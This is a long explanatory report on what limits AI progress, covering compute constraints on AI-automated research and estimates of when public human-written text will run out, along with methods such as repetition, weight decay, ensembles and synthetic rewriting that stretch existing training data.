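METR saw no major obstacles in compute, data or algorithms for the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion because its view had changed several times during the review. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning (thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

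Even a large increase in labour productivity may have a modest effect on overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Anthropic's estimate implied that they would have to work about 40 times as fast. In the production function with equal weights, a fivefold speed-up corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.75 and a 40-fold speed-up to about 0.5. These elasticities are rough, because one researcher working five times as fast can achieve more than five researchers who have to coordinate. Both estimates still imply that limited compute would prevent much of the gain from extra labour.

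### Fewer people, more chips

AI agents need compute for their own thinking as well as for the experiments they run. OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day in August, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. These are list prices, so OpenAI's actual costs are lower, but some researchers' agents may already cost more than the researchers do.

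Extra thinking can reduce the need for experiments, but it also uses chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the range for that estimate included no improvement. The total cost of a run rose by 53%.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since its records began in January 2025. More compute and better agents probably both contributed. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as other limits ease.

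On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers had other uses ready for most of the freed chips, as one would expect if compute was scarcer than ideas.

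Automation can therefore ease a shortage of researchers while making the shortage of chips worse. It will ease the shortage more for some kinds of researchers than for others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done. Cheaper AI lets a lab do more of the tasks that AI can already handle, but only more capable AI reduces the number of tasks that need people. If AI remains weak at choosing problems, people who choose them well will become more valuable as the other tasks get cheaper.

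### Will compute cap automated research?

The argument for a cap is that new methods need to be tested at frontier scale, where a single experiment can take a large part of a lab's compute. Better algorithms don't allow more of these tests, because they make the experiments and the final training run more efficient by the same proportion, and labs use the savings to train better models. A million AI researchers would then have to share the same few large runs. Small experiments may be a poor substitute for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

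If the elasticity is below 1, automated research could set off runaway progress only if each discovery made the next one much easier. But if discoveries did build on each other that strongly, human researchers alone could also have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that the trend points to AI able to design its own successors, but it adds the condition "given enough compute" and says that this outcome is not inevitable.

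But AI researchers could also make each experiment more useful. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) argues that good research taste multiplies the value of compute, because researchers who choose the right experiments learn more from the same chips. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could raise output above 2. If AI makes each unit of compute 2.3 times as productive, that ceiling rises to 4.6, and it keeps rising as the AI improves.

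AI could also get better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. A lab that can learn what it needs from a run a thousandth of the size can test a thousand times as many ideas with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu assume in their second version that this ability stays constant, so the argument for a cap would be weaker if AI made such predictions better than people do.

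Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress could keep accelerating without more compute or people only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the current figure at about 9%, not counting improvements in research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that each point now also makes experimental compute about 15% more productive on their tasks. If AI did all of a lab's research, that gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration under most of the assumptions they consider. If people still received a third of research spending and experiments took more than about 30%, it would not be enough.

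These calculations assume that the gains on TasteVal carry over to frontier research. Every TasteVal experiment ran on a single H100, so the results don't show whether better taste reduces the need for large experiments. The case for a cap depends on that need. In a more useful test, models and experts would use small experiments to predict which methods will work in a run hundreds of times larger.

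## Is public text running out?

Chatbots learned mainly from the open web. Around 80% of the tokens used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*. The best-known estimate of how much public human-written text exists comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), which put the stock at the equivalent of about 300 trillion training tokens. The paper gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when a training run would use all of it.

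### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues started with the pages that search engines can find. They estimated that Google's index holds 250 billion pages, that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up about four bytes:

$$250 \text{ billion} \times \frac{7{,}000}{4} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

A simulation that allowed for uncertainty in each number gave a slightly higher central estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The range is wide mostly because the number of pages could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

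They then adjusted the estimate for quality and repetition. Because much web text is poor, they judged that labs could use only 10% to 40% of the total, after removing duplicates, without hurting their models much. Labs can also train on the same text several times. Each pass improves the model less, but repetition still multiplies the effective amount of text by two to five. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens on the web is usable, about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text remain, and tripling that for repetition gives about 300 trillion. The 90% interval for the adjusted stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

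The same team's first estimate, in 2022, was far lower, at about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and the team predicted that labs would use them up by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Evidence that repeated text is still useful raised it by another factor of two to five. The stock of usable text can therefore grow a lot without anyone writing more, because labs learn to use more of the existing text.

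### How the forecast looks now

The 2024 forecast started from training sets of about 10 trillion tokens, growing 2.4-fold a year, which implies nearly 60 trillion in 2026. Developers have disclosed somewhat smaller sets. For 2025, *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of developers' own statements, gives about 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The largest total stated for 2026 appears to be 48 trillion, which *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives for the smaller of two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The table adds figures from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Microsoft AI (2026), and Willison on Inkling, Thinking Machines' first open-weight model.

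| Model | Year | Tokens | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion | Not stated | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 119 languages and dialects | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 2026 | 48 trillion | 26 trillion in a text stage, 22 trillion in a stage with images, video and audio | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| Inkling | 2026 | 45 trillion | Text, images, audio and video | Willison |
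| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | Web pages, code, mathematics, long documents | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 trillion | Public and licensed human-written data | Microsoft AI |

These totals are only roughly comparable. Developers split text into tokens differently, and *Motif 3* (2026) notes that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers tried. Some totals also include a lot of synthetic text. Arcee used over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its Trinity model, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*.

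If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year and tokens grow with its square root, demand doubles each year at the lower rate and grows 2.2-fold at the higher one. Starting from 48 trillion tokens in October 2026, yearly doubling reaches 300 trillion after

$$\log_2\frac{300}{48} \approx 2.6 \text{ years}$$

That is the middle of 2029, or early 2029 at the higher rate. The 2024 forecast had a central date of 2028.

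Compute gives a second way to check the date. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock could support a training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of about $5 \times 10^{26}$ for frontier pretraining in 2025. The remaining hundredfold increase would take about three years at recent growth rates, which again points to 2028.

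Disclosed training sets have grown more slowly than assumed in this calculation. The largest disclosed total rose by only 20% in the 18 months from Llama 4 Scout to MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and nearly half of the newer set comes from a training stage that includes media other than text. But most of the developers that publish these numbers have much less compute than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which don't publish theirs.

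### Smaller models, more text

Labs with many users often train smaller models on more text than Chinchilla's ratio suggests, which brings the date forward. If a lab uses $r$ tokens per parameter, the relation $C \approx 6ND$ gives the number of tokens it needs:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

Raising $r$ fivefold at the same compute therefore takes about 2.2 ($\sqrt{5}$) times as much text. The table shows when demand would reach different stocks if it starts from 48 trillion tokens and doubles every year.

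| Stock | Today's ratio | Ratio five times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | Autumn 2027 | Already passed |
| 300 trillion | Mid-2029 | Spring 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | Early 2031 | Around the start of 2030 |

Villalobos and colleagues also considered a ratio 100 times higher than Chinchilla's, which could be the most profitable choice if demand for AI responded strongly to better models. Training at that ratio would have used up the stock by 2025, but no disclosed training set came close to the size of the stock.

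DeepSeek's two V4 models show how far developers have moved from the old ratio of training tokens to parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Pro uses 49 billion and Flash 13 billion, but they trained on almost the same amount of text, which works out to about 670 tokens per active parameter for Pro and nearly 2,500 for Flash.

Estimates of how much data the frontier labs use depend heavily on these ratios. A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations needs about 41 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio and about 240 trillion at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Nobody outside the labs knows which figure is closer to the truth, since a lab with more compute might prefer a lower ratio. If the higher figure is closer, the largest labs are already near the limit and must be repeating text or adding other kinds of data.

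ByteDance may face a similar problem. It is training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, counting both active and inactive ones. At that ratio, ByteDance's model would train on about 200 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough, because a developer can add rarely active parameters without adding text in proportion.

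Better training methods could slow the growth in demand for text. The startup Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less compute. If the amount of text needed fell with the square root of compute, reaching the same ability would take about seven times fewer tokens. Labs have usually used such savings to train better models, though, so their total demand may not fall.

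If training runs came to need all the available public text, labs could still make some progress by training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could match the improvement from up to another hundredfold increase in compute with model size and data kept in balance.

### The web grows slowly

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web grows by between 0% and 10% a year. The amount of text on an average page has been growing by 2% to 4% a year, and the number of internet users has been growing at about the same rate, but Google's index seems to have stayed roughly the same size for a decade. Between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, so new pages may mostly be replacing lost ones.

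Over five years the web would grow by at most about 60%, while demand that doubles every year would grow 32-fold. Growth of 10% a year would delay the mid-2029 date by only about five months. Even a discovery that doubled the stock would delay it by only one year.

Paying people to write general text wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

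OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That was roughly a tenth to a quarter of what all internet users were uploading, an estimated 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens a year including private messages and closed platforms. The volume of AI text must be much larger now, since ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to more than 700 million by mid-2025. Most of this text stays in private conversations, so its volume is a poor guide to the AI-written share of the public web. But some is published, so any growth in the web since 2023 overstates the growth in human writing.

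AI-written pages could make the web less useful for training. Models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose the rarer parts of human language and become more uniform, a problem known as model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the risk. DeepSeek also removes mass-produced and templated pages from its web data to limit the problem. A single well-written AI article is harder to spot, but it may also do less harm, particularly if a person checked it first.

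### Does strict filtering waste text?

The estimate of the stock depends heavily on what counts as usable. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens, and their range of 10% to 40% for the usable share would leave between 13 trillion and 52 trillion. Well-known filtered collections are much smaller. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, filtered from a pool of 240 trillion.

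Mohri and colleagues tested whether labs would do better to keep the rest. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from that pool. The loosest kept about half of the text and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept about 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often for many passes, and measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections.

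For the smallest models, with 15 million parameters, most of the filters helped no matter how long training lasted. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Larger models seem able to learn from good text even when bad text is mixed in.

Mohri and colleagues found that models can learn even from deliberately ruined text. After enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better when the team added new documents with all their words in random order. A scrambled sentence about Paris and France still shows that the two words are related. Fluent text with wrong facts would be more harmful, because a model trained often on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. A small check of Common Crawl found few documents that contradicted the answers to exam questions, but the data used dates from before 2023 and contains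 little AI-written text.

Using the whole web takes enormous amounts of compute. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the full pool of web text would beat RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of it, at around $10^{30}$ operations. That is 2,000 times the frontier pretraining compute they cite for 2025, or about five years of growth at recent rates. They also cite a forecast that training runs will reach only a tenth of that $10^{30}$ by 2030.

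This is a very long extrapolation, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. The small samples also contained few duplicates, and the team didn't test mixture-of-experts models or later training stages. Even if the result holds, it won't end the shortage. At Chinchilla's ratio, a run of $10^{30}$ operations needs about 1,800 trillion tokens, more than seven times the entire unfiltered pool. Lighter filtering would be most useful before runs reach that size, because it would let labs add the better text among what they now discard.

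Some developers already keep weaker text and use quality scores to decide how often a model should see each text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open-source Marin project combined 152 open datasets and removed 2.1 trillion duplicate tokens. The project sorted the remaining text into 200 groups by topic and quality, then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to estimate how much to take from each group. Held thinks lower-quality documents are still useful because a model will have to process plenty of messy text in use.

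### The kinds of text that are short

A lab can have trillions of tokens of general web text and still lack good examples of the work it wants a model to do. The data released with *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family of models, illustrates what developers add. Web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter of it by file size. Mathematical solutions and dialogues make up another fifth, and most of the rest covers code, reasoning and planning. Much of this is rewritten or synthetic, which suggests the developers couldn't find enough ready-made.

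Public code is plentiful, but it mostly shows finished programs. An agent that works alongside a programmer needs examples of people clarifying what they want, correcting mistakes and switching tasks. MiniMax built a simulator of developers' behaviour to supply such examples for its M3 model.

Specialised knowledge is sparse in public text. When Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents that shared keywords with astronomy exam questions, only about 2 in 30 supported the right answer. Most of the others were unrelated to the question or didn't settle it. DeepSeek prioritised scientific papers and technical reports when collecting long documents for V4. It also built a larger multilingual collection to cover less common knowledge from different cultures.

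Smaller languages have much less text. A filter for English kept 28% of the Common Crawl sample. If the other 118 languages and dialects in Qwen3's training data split the other 72% equally, each would have about 0.6% of the sample, and the real distribution is far less even. A lab can't fix this shortage by loosening its filters, because a language with few writers has few pages, good or bad.

### Is it really "peak data"?

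OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds networks for sharing non-public information, disputes suggestions by Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever that AI has used up the available human data. It estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of the world's data, and that people, companies and governments hold most of the other 180 zettabytes.

That percentage is a poor measure of how much is left to learn from, because it counts bytes of every kind. MiMo-V2.6-Flash's 48 trillion tokens would take up only about 190 terabytes as plain text, roughly a billionth of 180 zettabytes, yet they cover a large part of what people have written in public. OpenMined's point about specialised data is stronger, because hospitals, insurers and laboratories hold records from which models could learn things they can't learn from the web.

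### What images, video and audio add

Images and video also extend the stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the web's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Adding these to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text would make the stock about four times as large. If they were as useful for training as text tokens, they would delay the shortage by about two years. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not prevent it.

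Developers disagree about how much of this material to use. In the stage that mixed text with other media, Xiaomi trained its smaller MiMo model on 22 trillion tokens but the larger one on only 3 trillion. This may be because the larger model costs more to train per token, but Xiaomi evidently didn't think its best model needed as much.

MiniMax is more optimistic. It found that documents that mix text and images, as web pages do, helped its models more than people commonly assume. The company says that, after rebuilding how it collects them, it can scale its training data to around 100 trillion tokens, about twice the largest total in the table of disclosed sets.

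## How far can existing data be stretched?

A lab that runs short of text can use extra compute to get more out of the text it has. It can train on the same text several times, change the training method so the model memorises less, combine several models, or have an AI model rewrite the text. Researchers usually express the benefit as a gain in data efficiency. A twofold gain means ordinary training would need twice as much distinct text to reach the same loss. If demand for text keeps doubling every year, even a fivefold gain at frontier scale would postpone a shortage by only a little over two years.

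### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what repetition is worth. They assumed that each repeat of a text is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. If a dataset has $U$ distinct tokens and the model makes $R$ further passes after the first, the training is worth as much as one pass through

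$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

fresh tokens. The constant $R^{*}$ sets how slowly repeats lose their value. The team's fit gave 15.4, which means that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last.

Four passes means three repeats, so $R$ is 3:

$$1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-3/15.4}\right) \approx 3.7$$

Four passes are therefore as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. For 40 passes, $R$ is 39 and the multiple is only 15.2. Further passes add almost nothing, because the multiple cannot exceed 16.4.

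The constant is uncertain. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted the same formula to their own models and got 4.4. The table shows how much this matters.

| Passes | Worth in fresh passes ($R^{*}$ = 15.4) | Worth in fresh passes ($R^{*}$ = 4.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 5.4 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 5.4 |

The two fits roughly agree about the first few passes, and a direct test supports them. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes over 44 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.5% higher than when they trained the same model for one pass over 178 billion. But the fits' estimates of the value of 40 passes differ almost threefold.

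The estimated 300 trillion tokens of public text is already triple the amount of distinct text, to allow for repetition, so training on the same text a few times won't extend it. Code can replace some prose, however. Muennighoff and colleagues filled up to half of an 84-billion-token training set with Python code without lowering the models' scores on language tasks.

### Overfitting

Too many passes over the same text make a model worse, although the formula implies that extra passes never do. This problem, called overfitting, occurs when the model starts to memorise the text, including accidental details that don't occur elsewhere. Its predictions of the training text keep improving while its predictions of new text get worse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million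 parameters on 75 million tokens. Its loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and then rose until the run ended at 100.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. Its simplest version is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

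The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, which rises with the number of repeats $R$ and the model size $N$ and falls with the amount of distinct text $U$. Larger models are penalised more because they have more capacity to memorise.

To test a more flexible version of this formula, the team trained the models that different formulas recommended for 500 million distinct tokens. With $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, the Chinchilla formula recommends 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the data, while the new one recommends 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The new formula's model was clearly better, with a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) of 17.7 against 20.4. The model that the Chinchilla formula recommended for half as much compute had reached 19.0, so doubling the compute under that formula made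 the result worse.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of repetition by comparing each repeated run with a run of the same length on fresh text. Almost all of the variation depended on a single number, the extra passes divided by the distinct tokens per parameter:

$$\Delta L \approx 0.02\left(\frac{R\,N}{U}\right)^{1.07}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the added loss in bits per byte of text. For a model with 20 distinct tokens per parameter, four passes add less than 0.003, which is barely measurable. With two distinct tokens per parameter, the added loss is almost 12 times as high.

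This helps explain why studies disagree about whether large models tolerate less repetition. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew with the model, the best number hardly changed. In every case, a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text.

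How the repeats are arranged also matters. Training on one part of the text several times in a row before moving to the next was much worse than going through the whole dataset repeatedly. Concentrating the repeats on a few documents also raised the loss. A lab that repeats a small, high-quality collection many times within a large dataset therefore runs a greater risk than you would expect from the average number of passes.

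The best number of passes also depends on the price of text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) shows that when text becomes more expensive, the cheapest plan uses a smaller dataset and more passes over it.

### Weight decay and ensembles

Weight decay is a standard way to limit overfitting. It shrinks the model's parameters slightly towards zero at each training step, so a learned pattern fades unless it keeps improving the model's predictions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that the usual setting of 0.1 is far too weak when text is scarce. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and tuned the number of passes over the data for each model size. At the usual setting, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best setting for both was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value.

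With weight decay tuned in this way, larger models were always better. For a model with $N$ billion parameters, the loss followed

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

Doubling the model's size roughly halves the distance to 3.43, but no size gets below it. Kim and colleagues compare methods by this limit. Researchers normally compare methods at equal compute, but the best method then depends on the amount of compute chosen, since one that does well with little compute may stop improving early. If compute grows much faster than text, a lab will care more about how much it can eventually get out of its text than about which method needs the least compute today.

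By this measure, an ensemble of models beats one enormous model. To build an ensemble, a lab trains several models from different random starting points and averages their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

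| Method at 200 million tokens | Estimated limit of the loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, one model | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble of large models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The 5.17-fold gain is extrapolated, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a 3.75-fold gain. Most of the improvement has therefore been demonstrated, though the exact limit is uncertain.

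An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every model has to process every request. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute needed by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model on the mixture. The new model was the size of a single member and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over one model.

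Training the ensemble takes about 11,000 times as much compute as training one model, sized by Chinchilla's ratio, for a single pass through the same data. The ensemble's five models have 1.4 billion parameters each, and training each of them for about 16 passes through 200 million tokens takes roughly $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations in total. The single model needs about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$. If a lab applied the same multiple to training on 100 trillion tokens, it would need more than 60,000 times the compute of a frontier pretraining run in 2025.

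The full method is therefore more practical for small, valuable collections. In another experiment, the team continued training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens. Strong weight decay didn't help here, so the gain came from repetition, smaller training batches and the ensemble.

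Labs can get part of the benefit with less compute. Strong weight decay adds no compute to a training step, and Lovelace and colleagues found that a setting of 1.0 reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for choosing weight decay and the learning rate from small runs. On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at $10^{19}$ operations and got worse with more compute. The new recipe reached 3.27 at $10^{19}$ operations. With ten times as much compute and more models in the ensemble, its loss fell below 3.20.

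### A formula for fixed data, and training on damaged text

The Chinchilla formula adds separate penalties for model size and limited text, so it can't reflect Xu and colleagues' finding that a shortage of text hurts large models more. A large model gains more from another 300 million tokens than a small one, which can't learn everything in the first 100 million.

Their replacement combines the two shortages before turning them into a loss:

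$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

When one term in the brackets is much larger than the other, reducing the smaller one hardly changes the result. The constant $\rho$ sets how abruptly the limiting factor switches from model size to the amount of text. The team fitted both formulas to runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for the new formula and 0.031 for Chinchilla's.

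Xu and colleagues also tested a way to make memorising harder. The model trains on each passage twice, once unchanged and once with random tokens hidden, and predicts the next token both times. The model is then less able to rely on accidental details, because any of them may be hidden. Adding this to strong weight decay had the same effect as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much distinct text. The method takes more compute per training step but does not change how the finished model runs.

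Chen and colleagues got a larger improvement by replacing some tokens with random wrong ones, training on reversed text and sometimes having the model predict a token further ahead. Together these changes lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.805. But they used a weight decay of only 0.033, so stronger weight decay might have produced part of the gain. Wu and colleagues reduced overfitting by keeping half of the parameters at zero and changing which half during training, which raised the repetition constant from 4.4 to 6.9.

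### Rewriting text with AI

Synthetic data can restate the same content in different words, so that a model learns the content without memorising the wording. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used an existing 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite 164,000 web documents in the style of an encyclopedia, up to 32 times each. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mix of the rewrites and the original 200 million tokens. Adding the rewrites reduced the model's loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, a 1.48-fold gain in data efficiency, but the loss had almost stopped falling by the 32nd rewrite.

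The team then joined all the rewrites of a document, followed by the original, into one long "megadoc". This raised the gain to 1.64, though the text was the same. The rewrites are usually less detailed than the original, so the model has to learn to fill in what they leave out. In a second kind of megadoc, the AI model split each document at 32 points and inserted an explanation of how the next part follows from what came before. This version had the largest gain, 1.80.

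Adding reasoning to the training text also helped in a much larger experiment. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had an open model write out an expert's thoughts about each document and placed them after the text. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the added thoughts and one without. The model trained with the thoughts needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same performance. By the end of training, it scored 50% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 19% for the other.

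They also limited the original text to 10 billion tokens and the training to 40 billion. The ordinary model was trained on the text four times and stopped improving much, while the model with added thoughts was trained on each document once and kept improving.

In both studies, though, the model that generated the extra text had been trained on far more data than the model being trained in the experiment. The megadocs, for example, came from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million in the experiment. Some of the gain may therefore be knowledge transferred from the generating model. A frontier lab has no stronger model to learn from, unless it trains on a rival's outputs. The megadoc team argues that knowledge transfer isn't the whole explanation, partly because more capable student models benefited more from the synthetic text.

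Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tried to keep outside knowledge out of the generated text. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write training text, rewarding it for good prose, faithfulness to the source, and text that the model being trained could still learn from. Whenever the model being trained stopped improving, they updated the writing model and generated a new batch. The trained models had between 400 million and 2 billion parameters and used a tenth of the text that Chinchilla's ratio calls for. The method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition. This gain isn't directly comparable with one measured against a model with carefully tuned weight decay, which is harder to beat.

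Synthetic data unconnected to real text has done much worse. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, trained models first on artificial patterns such as nested brackets, then on natural language. With the same total compute, this never beat training on natural language alone, even when only 100 million tokens of real text were available and training on natural language alone meant repeating them.

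### Do models get worse on their own output?

Model collapse, the loss of rarer content from one generation of models to the next, can happen by chance. Suppose one in 10,000 documents mentions an obscure fact, and a model writes 10,000 new documents, each with the same one-in-10,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents mentions the fact. If none does, a model trained only on them can't learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on that model's output.

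*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1% of its data is synthetic. Experiments that mix synthetic and human text have been more encouraging. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found that performance stayed within 3% of the baseline when up to 20% of the data was synthetic. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC collection is already about 30% synthetic.

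The type of synthetic text matters as well as the amount. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no deterioration after one round of training on rephrased web text mixed with natural text, but found signs of collapse with textbook-style synthetic data. Each rephrased document is based on a human-written one, so rare content is more likely to survive.

A model can even learn from text written by a model of its own size. In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues used a model with 300 million parameters to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original data. The new model performed better than the first.

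These experiments mostly cover a single round of training, while the theory covers many rounds. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) also shows, in a theoretical model, that keeping all the old data and adding synthetic data each round doesn't make successive models better. A lab that keeps its human text and rewrites it carefully can probably avoid collapse, but it can't expect to keep improving its models indefinitely by repeating the process. It has less control over unlabeled AI-written pages that enter its web data.

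### Would this work at the frontier?

Most of these experiments were small, typically using between 75 million and 6 billion distinct tokens. Even 6 billion is one 8,000th of the largest disclosed training set. The exceptions are Wang and colleagues, who used 100 billion tokens, and Muennighoff and colleagues, who used 178 billion. The 2025 ensemble study found a roughly fivefold gain at every size it tested, but its largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, so applying that result to a frontier model means extrapolating about 30,000-fold.

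There are reasons to expect different results at that scale. Labs that train on hundreds of tokens per parameter should see little overfitting from a few passes, so strong weight decay would have less overfitting to correct. By Baron and colleagues' rule, the best weight decay falls to about 1/26 of its value if the dataset and the model both grow a thousandfold and the number of passes stays the same. The finding that labs should use 30 times the normal weight decay therefore applies to small datasets and very large models, and labs can't simply copy it.

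Developers have disclosed only parts of their practice. Meta trained Galactica, a science model from 2022, on 4.25 passes through its data. Lovelace and colleagues report that the developers of OLMo, a family of open models, repeat selected high-quality collections more often than the rest. Some developers, such as Arcee, also use large amounts of synthetic text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose too little for outsiders to tell how often they repeat text or how much of their training text is synthetic.

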